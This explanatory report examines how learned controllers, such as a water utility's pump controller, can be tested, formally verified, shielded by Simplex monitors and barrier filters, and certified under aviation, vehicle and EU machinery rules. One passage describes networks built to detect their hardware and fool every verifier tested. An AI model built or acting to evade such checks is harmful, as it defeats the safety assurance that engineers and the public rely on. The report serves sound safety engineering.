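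In the review, the recruiter has to judge the application and should not depend on either version of the model. The GDPR does not entitle the applicant to a new score from the better model, and a new score would not be human intervention. The delay matters more than the version, because someone else may have the job by the time the employer answers. Under the GDPR, the employer normally has a month to answer a request and can take two more if it is complex. The employer could still consider the applicant for the next vacancy, and she can claim compensation if the breach caused her damage.

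The same fault may have affected the other 179 rejected applicants without their knowing it. Neither Article 22 nor Article 86 expressly obliges the employer to reopen decisions that nobody has contested. The employer could still run the May applications through the July version and have a recruiter read those whose places changed most.

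## What can be proved or tested about a learned controller

If the water controller floods a street, the AI Act gives the residents no right to an explanation. They depend on what engineers established about the controller beforehand and on the devices that limit what it can do while it runs.

### Why the usual software evidence is missing

Engineers normally build confidence in safety-critical software line by line. Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on software, they link each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the results, as *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes. They also check that every line of code serves a requirement, which can expose functions nobody asked for.

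A reviewer of a hand-written pump controller could find the line that slows the pumps above a certain pressure. The learned controller's code mostly multiplies and adds, and almost the same code could run the CV ranker. The controller's behaviour comes from its parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) concludes that the DO-178 process fails at this point.

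Code coverage, the share of program lines that the tests execute, has the same weakness. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of each neural network's program, but activated at most 34 per cent of any network's neurons, its basic computing units, and under 2 per cent in the networks trained on a large image collection. Activating every neuron would not be enough either, because the combinations matter. A network with 300 neurons that are each either on or off has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

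### How many failure-free hours a test needs

Engineers can instead run the controller and wait for failures. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of p an hour. The chance of T hours without a failure is then e^(−pT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the test must be long enough that a controller with rate p would pass it only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−pT) = 0.05, so pT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/p.

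| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 an hour | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 an hour | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million an hour | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion an hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

One failure during the test raises the required test time from 3/p to about 4.7/p hours. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, the utility would then need about 474,000 hours in total.

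The last row is the usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil airliners, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They do not think it excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. They also note that if a system runs for t₀ hours without a failure, someone with no earlier knowledge of it should put the probability that it will survive another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After one faultless year, the chance of a second is therefore only 50%.

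Running many copies shortens the wait. A hundred identical controllers in a hundred cities would collect 300,000 hours in about four months, but the cities would have to resemble the one where the utility plans to use the controller. The copies would also have to stay identical, and controllers that keep learning during operation do not.

### Simulation and rare events

A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time can simulate 300,000 hours in 300 hours, and 10,000 such simulators could complete 3 billion hours in under two weeks. But these runs would test the controller only in the simulated city. If real pressure sensors sometimes freeze in winter and the simulated ones never do, no number of runs will show how the controller reacts to a frozen sensor.

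Even in a realistic simulator, most runs are wasted on ordinary conditions. Rare-event sampling makes dangerous conditions more common, then adjusts the risk estimate to correct for the change. Suppose a water main can burst only if a sensor fault and a pump fault coincide, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a given run. Engineers raise both chances to 1 in 10. That makes the combination 10,000 times more frequent, so they count each burst as 1/10,000 of a burst. If 20 of 10,000 runs end in a burst, the estimated risk is 20 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 10,000, or 2 in 10 million per run. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million runs, on average, to produce one such burst.

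The estimate is accurate only if the assumed fault rates are. If lightning tends to knock out the sensor and the pump together, so that both fail in 1 run in 10,000, the true risk is a hundred times higher than the estimate. Engineers must also know which faults to make more common, and a learned controller may fail under conditions that nobody thought of as faults.

### Whether an update resets the count

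Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the software. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the software for a long time afterwards. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. Repairing such a fault hardly improves the system and could do great harm if the repair is bad.

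Retraining changes a controller far more than a typical repair does, so on this argument the count of failure-free hours restarts with every new version, whether or not the law requires a new assessment. A controller that the utility replaces every month runs for at most about 730 hours per version. By the 3/p rule, 730 hours without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one per 243 hours. An online learner that changes every minute runs for only a minute per version.

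The utility could instead treat the controller and its learning procedure as one system and count all its hours together, but the rule assumes a constant failure rate, and later updates can give the controller parameters it has never had before. A good first year is weak evidence about how it will perform with those parameters. The evidence remains sound only for parts that the updates don't change, which is a strong reason to keep the safety functions in separate, fixed components.

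### Proving a property of a network

A test checks one input at a time, while a formal proof can cover every input in a range. A verification program proves that a network's output has a stated property throughout the range, finds an input for which it doesn't, or stops without an answer.

A very small network illustrates the method. Let x be the gap between measured and desired pressure, which ranges from −1 to 1 bar. The network calculates the size of the change in pump speed, in percentage points, as 10 × ReLU(x) + 10 × ReLU(−x). A ReLU, the most common kind of neuron in such proofs, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The utility wants to prove that the change never exceeds 15 points.

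- *Simple bounds:* each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, so the change is at most 20. This proves nothing, because the calculation ignores the fact that x and −x cannot both be positive.
- *Splitting:* if x is positive or zero, the second ReLU gives 0 and the change is at most 10. If x is negative, the first gives 0 and the change is again at most 10. The two cases cover everything, so the property holds.
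- *Linear bounds:* between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1 whatever x is, so the change is at most 10, and no splitting is necessary.

Leading verifiers calculate linear bounds layer by layer and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. A solver such as *Reluplex* (2017) instead searches for an input that would break the rule. It writes the network as a set of equations and adds the condition that the change exceeds 15. It starts with values that violate some of the equations or ReLUs and fixes the violations one by one, splitting a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases only after repeated fixes. If it finds that no such input exists, it has proved that the network obeys the rule. In practice, it often needed to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs.

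### ACAS Xu and the latest verifiers

*Reluplex* was tried on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally used a table of more than 2 GB that listed the best advice, such as a weak left turn, for each situation. Because certified aircraft computers have little memory, researchers replaced the table with 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, totalling less than 3 MB. The developers had already simulated 1.5 million encounters, but simulations could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points. *Reluplex* could check, for instance, whether a network ever gives unnecessary turning advice in a defined region. On eight simpler test questions, it needed at most 93 seconds each, while a leading commercial solver answered only three within four hours.

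These networks are now an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives some of its results:

| Subject | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
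|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictions | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size is not the only obstacle, since the winner solved every problem on the largest network but missed many on a much smaller type. Another tool solved all 200 of the transformer problems. The scope of the property also matters. Image problems usually involve checking whether tiny changes to one picture can alter its classification, whereas a safety certificate for a controller has to hold in every state the plant might reach.

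The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winning tool, 94 from the tool in fourth place and 955 from an early prototype. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but users have to trust an answer of "proved" that comes without a checkable proof. The organisers want future verifiers to supply proofs that another program can check.

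A correct proof may not apply to the program that runs the pumps, because verifiers analyse the network as an exact mathematical function, while a computer runs a rounded version of it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the computer they run on and change their behaviour accordingly, which fooled every verifier tested. An honest engineering firm would not build such a network, but ordinary rounding could still make a proved property fail close to a limit. The utility should therefore prove the controller's properties with a margin and test it on the hardware it will run on.

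### From the network to the closed loop

A network can have every property its designers proved and still cause an accident, because those properties concern single outputs. Safety depends on a long sequence of outputs, each of which changes the situation the network responds to next. To verify this closed loop, engineers need a model of the physical system being controlled, such as the aircraft or the pipes, as well as the network.

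Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the collision-avoidance networks assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every command immediately and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other, and found that the system could reach them from safe starting points. Their program usually found an example in less than a minute. In one case, the system turned its own aircraft back into the path of a faster one coming from behind.

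Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, Bak and Tran found only about seven near-collisions in 150 million simulated encounters. The system's own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet a second in any of them, while the backward search found a near-collision at 964 feet a second.

Bak and Tran proved safety when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second, by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and angles before the network sees them, which makes it behave like a large table. The same method could work for a simple pump controller with four readings. If each reading were rounded to one of 50 values, there would be 6.25 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. The utility's controller has 200 readings,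 which makes trying every input impossible.

Most other methods work forwards, calculating the set of all states the system could be in after each step. Keeping that set small is difficult. Suppose the pressure is within 0.1 bar of its target and the controller always corrects half the error, so that the error shrinks to at most 0.05 bar. A verifier that analyses the pipes and the controller separately doesn't account for the fact that the correction always opposes the error. It therefore adds the largest possible correction, 0.05 bar, to the largest possible error, 0.1 bar, and gets 0.15 bar. After ten steps, it would report a possible error of almost 6 bar, when the true error is at most about 0.0001 bar.

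*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) avoids much of this growth by analysing the network and the plant together. Its tool, CLIPPER, solved 10 of 12 standard closed-loop problems, more than any competitor. The required property holds in eight of the 12, and CLIPPER proved six of those. None of the tools compared, including CLIPPER, could handle a quadrotor drone or a spacecraft docking. The problems have at most 12 state variables and run for at most 50 steps, which would be 50 minutes for the water controller. A city's pipe network has far more variables and runs for years.

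A proof that no single step can take the system out of a safe region covers unlimited time, because the same argument applies to every later step. The safety certificates in the competition table work this way, but the systems they cover have only two to six state variables. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as still infeasible and recommends adding protection at run time.

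### AI-written proofs for control

AI may reduce the work of proving properties of controllers. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and can repeat the check automatically whenever the system changes. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) provides a library of theorems on stability and on regions that a system cannot leave.

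AI systems can now write very difficult proofs of this kind. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) mentions this result but says control engineers have not yet widely adopted proof assistants. Its examples from control are mostly general theorems and small systems, such as a controller that swings a pendulum upright. *PROVE-RT* (2026) uses language models to write proofs about real-time systems, which must respond within fixed deadlines.

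AI also helps to build verifiers. In two months, a two-person team used the coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. A proof in Lean still offers better assurance than the result of an AI-written verifier, because Lean rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

A prover cannot check whether the equations match the pipes. Littlewood and Strigini objected to formal methods on the same grounds in 1993, arguing that a proof concerns a description of the product and its surroundings, not the product itself. If the utility's model leaves out a valve that a contractor closed last year, even a flawless proof will apply to a network that differs from the real one.

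### Simplex and shielding

Engineers who cannot fully verify a learned controller can instead limit what it can do. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its parts as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The design was originally meant for testing new controllers on critical systems and updating them safely during operation, so it suits learned systems well.

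The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still prevent harm. Suppose the learned controller can raise the pressure by up to 0.3 bar before the next check, and the pressure can rise another 0.2 bar while the safe controller takes effect. With a limit of 6.0 bar, the monitor must switch at 5.5 bar. If engineers can prove only that this second rise stays below 0.4 bar, the monitor must switch at 5.3 bar, even though the physical system is the same. The less engineers can prove about the safe controller, the less freedom the learned one gets, which Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) identify as a main limit of Simplex in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their design for mobile robots chooses between several safe controllers according to the situation, and it kept the system safe when they deliberately introduced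 faults.

The safe controller also has to be a different kind of controller from the learned one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that plain redundancy protects poorly against design faults that the copies share, and that such faults are common in learned components. Two networks trained on the same records would probably both fail in the first drought. A simple formula is a better backup, but it will still fail along with the network if both read the same broken sensor.

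Shielding replaces individual unsafe actions instead of switching controllers. Engineers divide the possible states into cells, for example by pressure and tank level, and remove the dangerous ones. They then remove every cell where no action is certain to lead to a remaining cell, and repeat this until there are no more to remove. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in the remaining cells, and replaces any other command. With ten levels per variable, six variables give a million cells and twelve give a trillion, so the method suits systems with few variables.

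### A barrier function for the water main

A control barrier function avoids the table by measuring how far the system is from danger. For the main with its limit of 6.0 bar, let h = 6.0 − pressure. The controller may use up only a fixed share of this distance at each step, here a decay factor of 0.2:

next h ≥ (1 − 0.2) × h.

At 5.0 bar, h is 1.0, so the next h must be at least 0.8 and the next pressure at most 5.2 bar. From 5.2, the pressure may rise to 5.36, then to about 5.49, in ever smaller steps. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a short proof that the pressure never exceeds the limit. After k steps, h is at least 0.8ᵏ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

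The filter uses a model to predict the next pressure. If the prediction can be wrong by up to 0.1 bar, the filter must keep the predicted pressure at or below 5.1 bar to ensure that the actual pressure doesn't exceed 5.2 bar. It changes a command only when the prediction would exceed 5.1 bar, and then as little as possible. Suppose the pressure is 5 bar, each percentage point of pump speed adds 0.02 bar, and the learned controller commands a 12-point increase. The model predicts 5.24 bar, so the filter reduces the increase to 5 points, which gives a predicted pressure of 5.1 bar.

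Model error reduces the range of pressures the utility can hold steady by more than the error itself. At 5.5 bar, the rule allows a next pressure of up to 5.6, so with a model error of 0.1 bar the predicted pressure can be at most 5.5. Above 5.5 bar, the filter requires a predicted fall even if the controller would otherwise hold the pressure steady. The 0.1 bar error therefore removes 0.5 bar (0.1 ÷ 0.2) from the steady operating range, and halving the error would recover 0.25 bar.

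The guarantee covers any learned controller, however bad, but only under several conditions:

- *The model error stays below 0.1 bar.* This is itself a claim from testing. A year of readings contains 525,600 minutes. If none shows a larger error, the 3/p rule supports only the claim that larger errors occur less than once in about four months, even if the minutes are independent.
- *The sensor is right.* If it reads 0.3 bar too low, the true pressure could reach 6.3 bar while the filter appears to be working.
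- *The pumps can do what the filter asks.* At 5.9 bar, it requires a predicted fall to 5.82, or 4 points less pump speed. If the pumps respond too slowly, the proof no longer applies.
- *Nothing dangerous happens between checks.* A fast fault could use up the whole margin well before the filter's next check, so the utility still needs its automatic trip.

Limits can also conflict. The pump speed that keeps the main in the valley below 6.0 bar may leave a hydrant on the hill without enough pressure. In that case no command satisfies both limits, and the engineers must have decided beforehand which limit takes priority.

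*The Space-Time Transform* (2026) shows that some barrier filters can respond to small measurement errors with commands beyond what the equipment can deliver. Smoothing the readings first reduces jitter in the commands but weakens the safety guarantee. A filter can also destabilise a controller that was stable without it, a problem that *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) solves for one class of linear systems. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that such filters in vehicles mainly prevent immediate dangers, not failure of the whole mission. Similarly, the water filter could keep the pressure within limits overnight but let the tank run empty.

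### What is provable while the controller learns

The strongest guarantees for controllers that learn in service come from adaptive control, a branch of engineering much older than deep learning. An adaptive controller follows a planned pressure curve and adjusts a few uncertain numbers in a known formula, such as how strongly the pumps affect the pressure. Let e be the gap between actual and planned pressure, d the error in the estimated number, and g the learning rate. In a standard design, the rule for updating the estimate ensures that

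V = e² + d²/g

never increases. The gap can therefore never exceed the square root of V's starting value. If e starts at 0, d is at most 0.6 and g is 4, then V starts at no more than 0.09 and the gap stays within 0.3 bar. Over time it shrinks towards zero.

That proves stability but not safety, since the actual pressure could reach 6.2 bar when the planned pressure is 5.9, while the controller is still learning. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) applies the safety filter to the plan and leaves a margin for the error during adaptation. Here, the plan would have to stay below 5.7 bar.

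The proof holds only if the formula has the right structure and the unknown number stays constant. A new leak changes that number, so d can jump and the calculation has to start again from a larger V. A higher learning rate tightens the bound in the proof, but it also makes the controller react to noise and delays that the formula leaves out.

A neural network that adjusts all its parameters in service does not fit this theory. One compromise is to train the network beforehand and then adjust only a few coefficients that combine its outputs. The controller is then again a fixed formula with a few uncertain numbers, so a similar argument can apply, as long as some combination of the outputs closely matches the real system. A trial on real pumps could show that such a design works on hardware, but a few weeks would be far too short to establish a low failure rate.

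Another option is to let a copy of the network learn while the verified version runs the pumps. Engineers verify the copy at intervals and install it only if the proof succeeds. For the six problems it certified, CLIPPER took between half a second and 14 minutes, so a nightly check would be realistic for a small system. The controller could not adapt minute by minute, but it would rarely need to adapt that quickly to leaks, seasons or new housing.

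If the whole network must learn continuously, the best available guarantee comes from a fixed barrier filter around it, because the filter's proof doesn't depend on what the controller has learned. The filter's own model must stay fixed too, because every update would require new evidence for the 0.1 bar error bound. The utility can compare that model's predictions with the measured pressure every minute. If the error exceeds 0.1 bar, the guarantee no longer holds, and the backup controller should take over.

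## Certifying learned systems in aviation, road vehicles and machinery

Engineers can prove or test parts of a learned controller, and under the AI Act the water utility itself decides whether their evidence is good enough. Makers of aircraft and cars usually have to persuade a public authority before the product enters service, and makers of some machines that learn will soon need an outside assessor.

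### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so in the United States. A manufacturer agrees with the agency on how it will show that the design meets each requirement, and gets a type certificate only once the agency accepts the evidence.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much people leave to them. The examples here are illustrative:

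| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI processes information without any link to a decision | Software that sorts engine data in the background |
| 1 | The AI assists, and a person makes every decision | A camera system that points out other aircraft to the pilot |
| 2 | The AI acts by itself, and a person supervises and can override it | Software that adjusts the route while the pilot watches |
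| 3 | The AI acts with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone without a remote pilot |

The assurance level is a separate scale that reflects how much harm a failure could do. A Level 1 system that gives warnings can therefore need stricter evidence than a Level 2 system that plans routes, if a wrong warning is more dangerous than a wrong route.

Level 3 is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's human oversight requirement. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on EASA's latest concept paper, the agency proposes two solutions. A remote person could step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" could do the supervisor's job. The second relies on a strained reading of Article 14, which requires that "natural persons" can oversee a system.

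### Learning assurance step by step

EASA's method for learned systems is called learning assurance. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. The first V produces a trained model and the second turns it into software on board. For a camera system that finds the runway during landing, the work would run roughly as follows:

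1. Engineers define the operational design domain, the exact conditions the system has to handle, such as daylight, visibility above 5 km and paved runways.
2. They write requirements for the data, then collect and label images and check that these cover the whole domain.
3. They choose the type of model, the training method and the measures of success.
4. They train the model and test it on images kept out of training.
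5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They test the converted model on that computer, since rounding can change its output.
7. They verify the complete system against its requirements, and someone independent checks the data and the training.

The domain partly makes up for the lack of a traceable link between requirements and code. Although engineers can't trace an output to a written rule, they can show that it occurred under conditions for which they had collected evidence.

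That makes coverage of the domain crucial. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes and checking the data in each. Five conditions, such as distance and cloud cover, with ten ranges each give 100,000 boxes, and ten such conditions give 10 billion. Ten million images would leave at least 99.9 per cent of them empty, so engineers have to argue that some conditions don't interact or that some combinations never occur.

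EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may do on new cases than on the tested ones. For a fixed model and n independent test cases, one standard bound puts the true error rate, with 95 per cent confidence, at no more than

observed error rate + √(ln 20 / (2n)).

Testing on 10,000 images leaves a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 1 in 100,000 would require about 15 billion images. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, and points to formal verification as a response.

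EASA accepts that it can't verify every behaviour of a learned system, and aims to keep the uncertainty within known bounds. Under its concept paper, an AI system that demonstrably made flying safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The idea is sensible, since people can also die when a useful warning system is refused. But the safety gain is estimated before the system enters wide service, and the lower assurance level means less evidence on how the system itself might fail.

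### The 2025 proposal and what followed

Concept papers are not binding. EASA published its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post from the drone site 120mAGL, says the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would bring this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation during 2026. EASA's September list of recent work did not include the second proposal.

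The list included a new concept paper, published on 3 June 2026. The paper adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The technical guidance is therefore about to cover more kinds of system than the proposed rules do.

The original AI Act required the Commission to take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when making rules on aircraft design, air traffic management and drones. The amendments of July 2026 extended this obligation to rules on pilot training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers, a change the European Union described as a technical correction.

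### The industry standard and the FAA

EASA's rules will need a standard that engineers can work from. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are preparing one together, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describes a first edition that covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that do not change once in service.

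It also stops at development assurance level C. Aviation uses five levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Level C is for "major" failures, which might injure passengers or greatly increase the crew's workload. For airliners, such failures should normally occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. By the blog's account, a learned system whose failure would be worse than major but not catastrophic could fall within EASA's proposed rules and have no standard to follow.

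The first SAE ballot on the draft standard drew about 1,800 comments. The standard was due to be published in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. Until that work leads to a new edition, the standard does not cover a controller trained by trial and error in a simulator, even if the controller stops learning once delivered.

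The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Learned AI can be assured as part of ordinary design and validation, according to the roadmap as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. For learning AI, the FAA warns that a system "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", as quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The agency wants a separate method of assurance for such systems and suggests gaining experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones first. NASA set a precedent in the mid-2000s by flying a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that adapted its controls in flight, but it was a research aircraft with a test pilot on board.

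Approvals have come more slowly than EASA hoped. Dubois reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* that the agency expected to be able to certify a first Level 1 system in 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois described the likely candidates as a system that warns of runway overruns, followed by one that detects other aircraft. It is unclear whether either has been approved.

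### Type approval for automated driving

Cars in the EU need type approval. A national authority, such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, approves a type of vehicle based on documents, audits and tests, and the manufacturer can then sell that type throughout the EU.

In December 2021, Germany granted Mercedes-Benz the first approval for automated lane keeping, which still needs a driver. The Commission adopted separate rules for driverless vehicles in August 2022. As adopted, they allowed approval only in small series, which for cars means a limit of 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

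A UN regulation may now allow larger numbers of autonomous vehicles. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists it as covering cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheelers. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries object.

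The forum adopted a parallel text for countries that don't use type approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to carry out monitoring after sale. None of these requirements prescribes how the software must work, so a manufacturer can use learned components throughout.

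### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. It starts with a main claim, here that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

Suppose one of the smaller claims is that the car stops for a pedestrian on an unlit road at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second. If the software takes half a second to react, the car covers 7 metres before braking. It then needs another 13.9² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 16 metres, to stop at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The camera must therefore recognise the pedestrian from at least 23 metres away.

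In 3,000 tests at night, the camera detects the pedestrian every time. From this, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the fleet meets 10,000 such pedestrians a year, that could mean ten misses a year. The manufacturer therefore adds an emergency brake with its own radar, which fails to react to 1 pedestrian in 100. Together, the two would miss one pedestrian in ten years, but only if their failures are independent. If heavy rain impairs both, the combined miss rate could be many times higher, so the safety case also needs evidence about rain.

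An assessor should look for such hidden assumptions first, because a long safety case can include one unsupported claim of independence among hundreds of sound test reports. Manufacturers write their own safety cases and naturally look for evidence that supports the conclusion.

In an audit of the safety management system, the authority examines how the company finds hazards, controls its suppliers, decides on releases and responds to crashes. An auditor might pick a near miss from the records and check whether it led to a new test. The audit can show that the company is likely to notice problems, but not that this year's model recognises pedestrians in the rain.

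### How a car gets new software

UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies to new cars, governs software updates. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update process. Before each release, it must determine whether the update affects any approved system. If so, the approval authority must extend the approval or grant a new one before the update goes out. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasons and sends out the update. Identification numbers in the vehicle link its software to the approval.

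A retrained model for recognising pedestrians affects an approved driving system. Manufacturers can still learn from cars on the road by collecting difficult scenes, retraining the model centrally and submitting the new version for assessment. A car that changed its own driving model would be hard to fit into this procedure, because nobody could assess the update before it took effect.

The UN working group hasn't decided how large a change to an automated driving system must be to require a new assessment. Its May 2026 list of remaining work, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "system updates and thresholds" and the practical side of monitoring in service. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, supports the rules but calls them the beginning of a framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

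### American self-certification

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a car before sale. The standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test cars, investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. States can require permits for driverless vehicles.

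In October 2023, California authorities acted quickly against the driverless taxi company Cruise, but only after one of its taxis had injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. Another car had thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November.

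Self-certification lets companies improve their software quickly, and experience on the road can reveal failures that no assessor would have thought to test for. Approval in advance gives the public some protection against the first failure, but it might not have prevented this one, because an assessor could easily have accepted pulling over as a safe response to a collision. The parallel UN text could narrow the gap between the two approaches, because countries such as the United States may adopt it into national law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains.

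### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

Most machine manufacturers in the EU assess their own products. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, makes an exception for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. Part A of its Annex I lists them among the products that a notified body must always assess, even if the manufacturer follows every standard. The same applies to such systems built into a machine, though the notified body then examines only the system.

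The regulation also sets limits on the learning:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine's behaviour is foreseeably meant to evolve after sale.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
- The machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
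- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

Suppose a factory robot may move at up to 1 metre a second near people. It could learn faster ways to pack boxes within that limit, but it could not learn to raise the limit, even if nobody had been hurt for a month.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether Part A covers frozen models, which no longer change after training. The robot's person-detection camera uses a frozen model trained on images. On a literal reading, Part A does not apply because the camera's behaviour does not evolve. On a broader reading, Part A does apply because the reference to machine learning covers any behaviour that came from training. The broader reading fits the wording less well but better serves the regulation's purpose, since a frozen network is also hard to check.

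The doubt matters less if a supplier sells the camera system separately. Devices that detect people are also listed in Part B of the annex, where a manufacturer may assess its own product only if it follows standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Standards for learned detection are still missing, so the supplier would need a notified body on either reading. A robot maker that builds its own frozen camera system into the robot could more plausibly avoid outside assessment. Such a robot might then not count as high-risk under the AI Act's product route either, in which case the future AI requirements for machinery would not cover it. The Commission should settle what the phrase means before it writes those requirements.

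### What covers a learning robot until 2028

The rules for machinery change twice within two years:

| Period | What applies to a newly marketed learning robot |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive of 2006, which requires safe control systems but does not mention learning |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its limits on learning and its rules on outside assessment |
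| By 2 August 2028 | The same regulation, with added requirements for high-risk AI |

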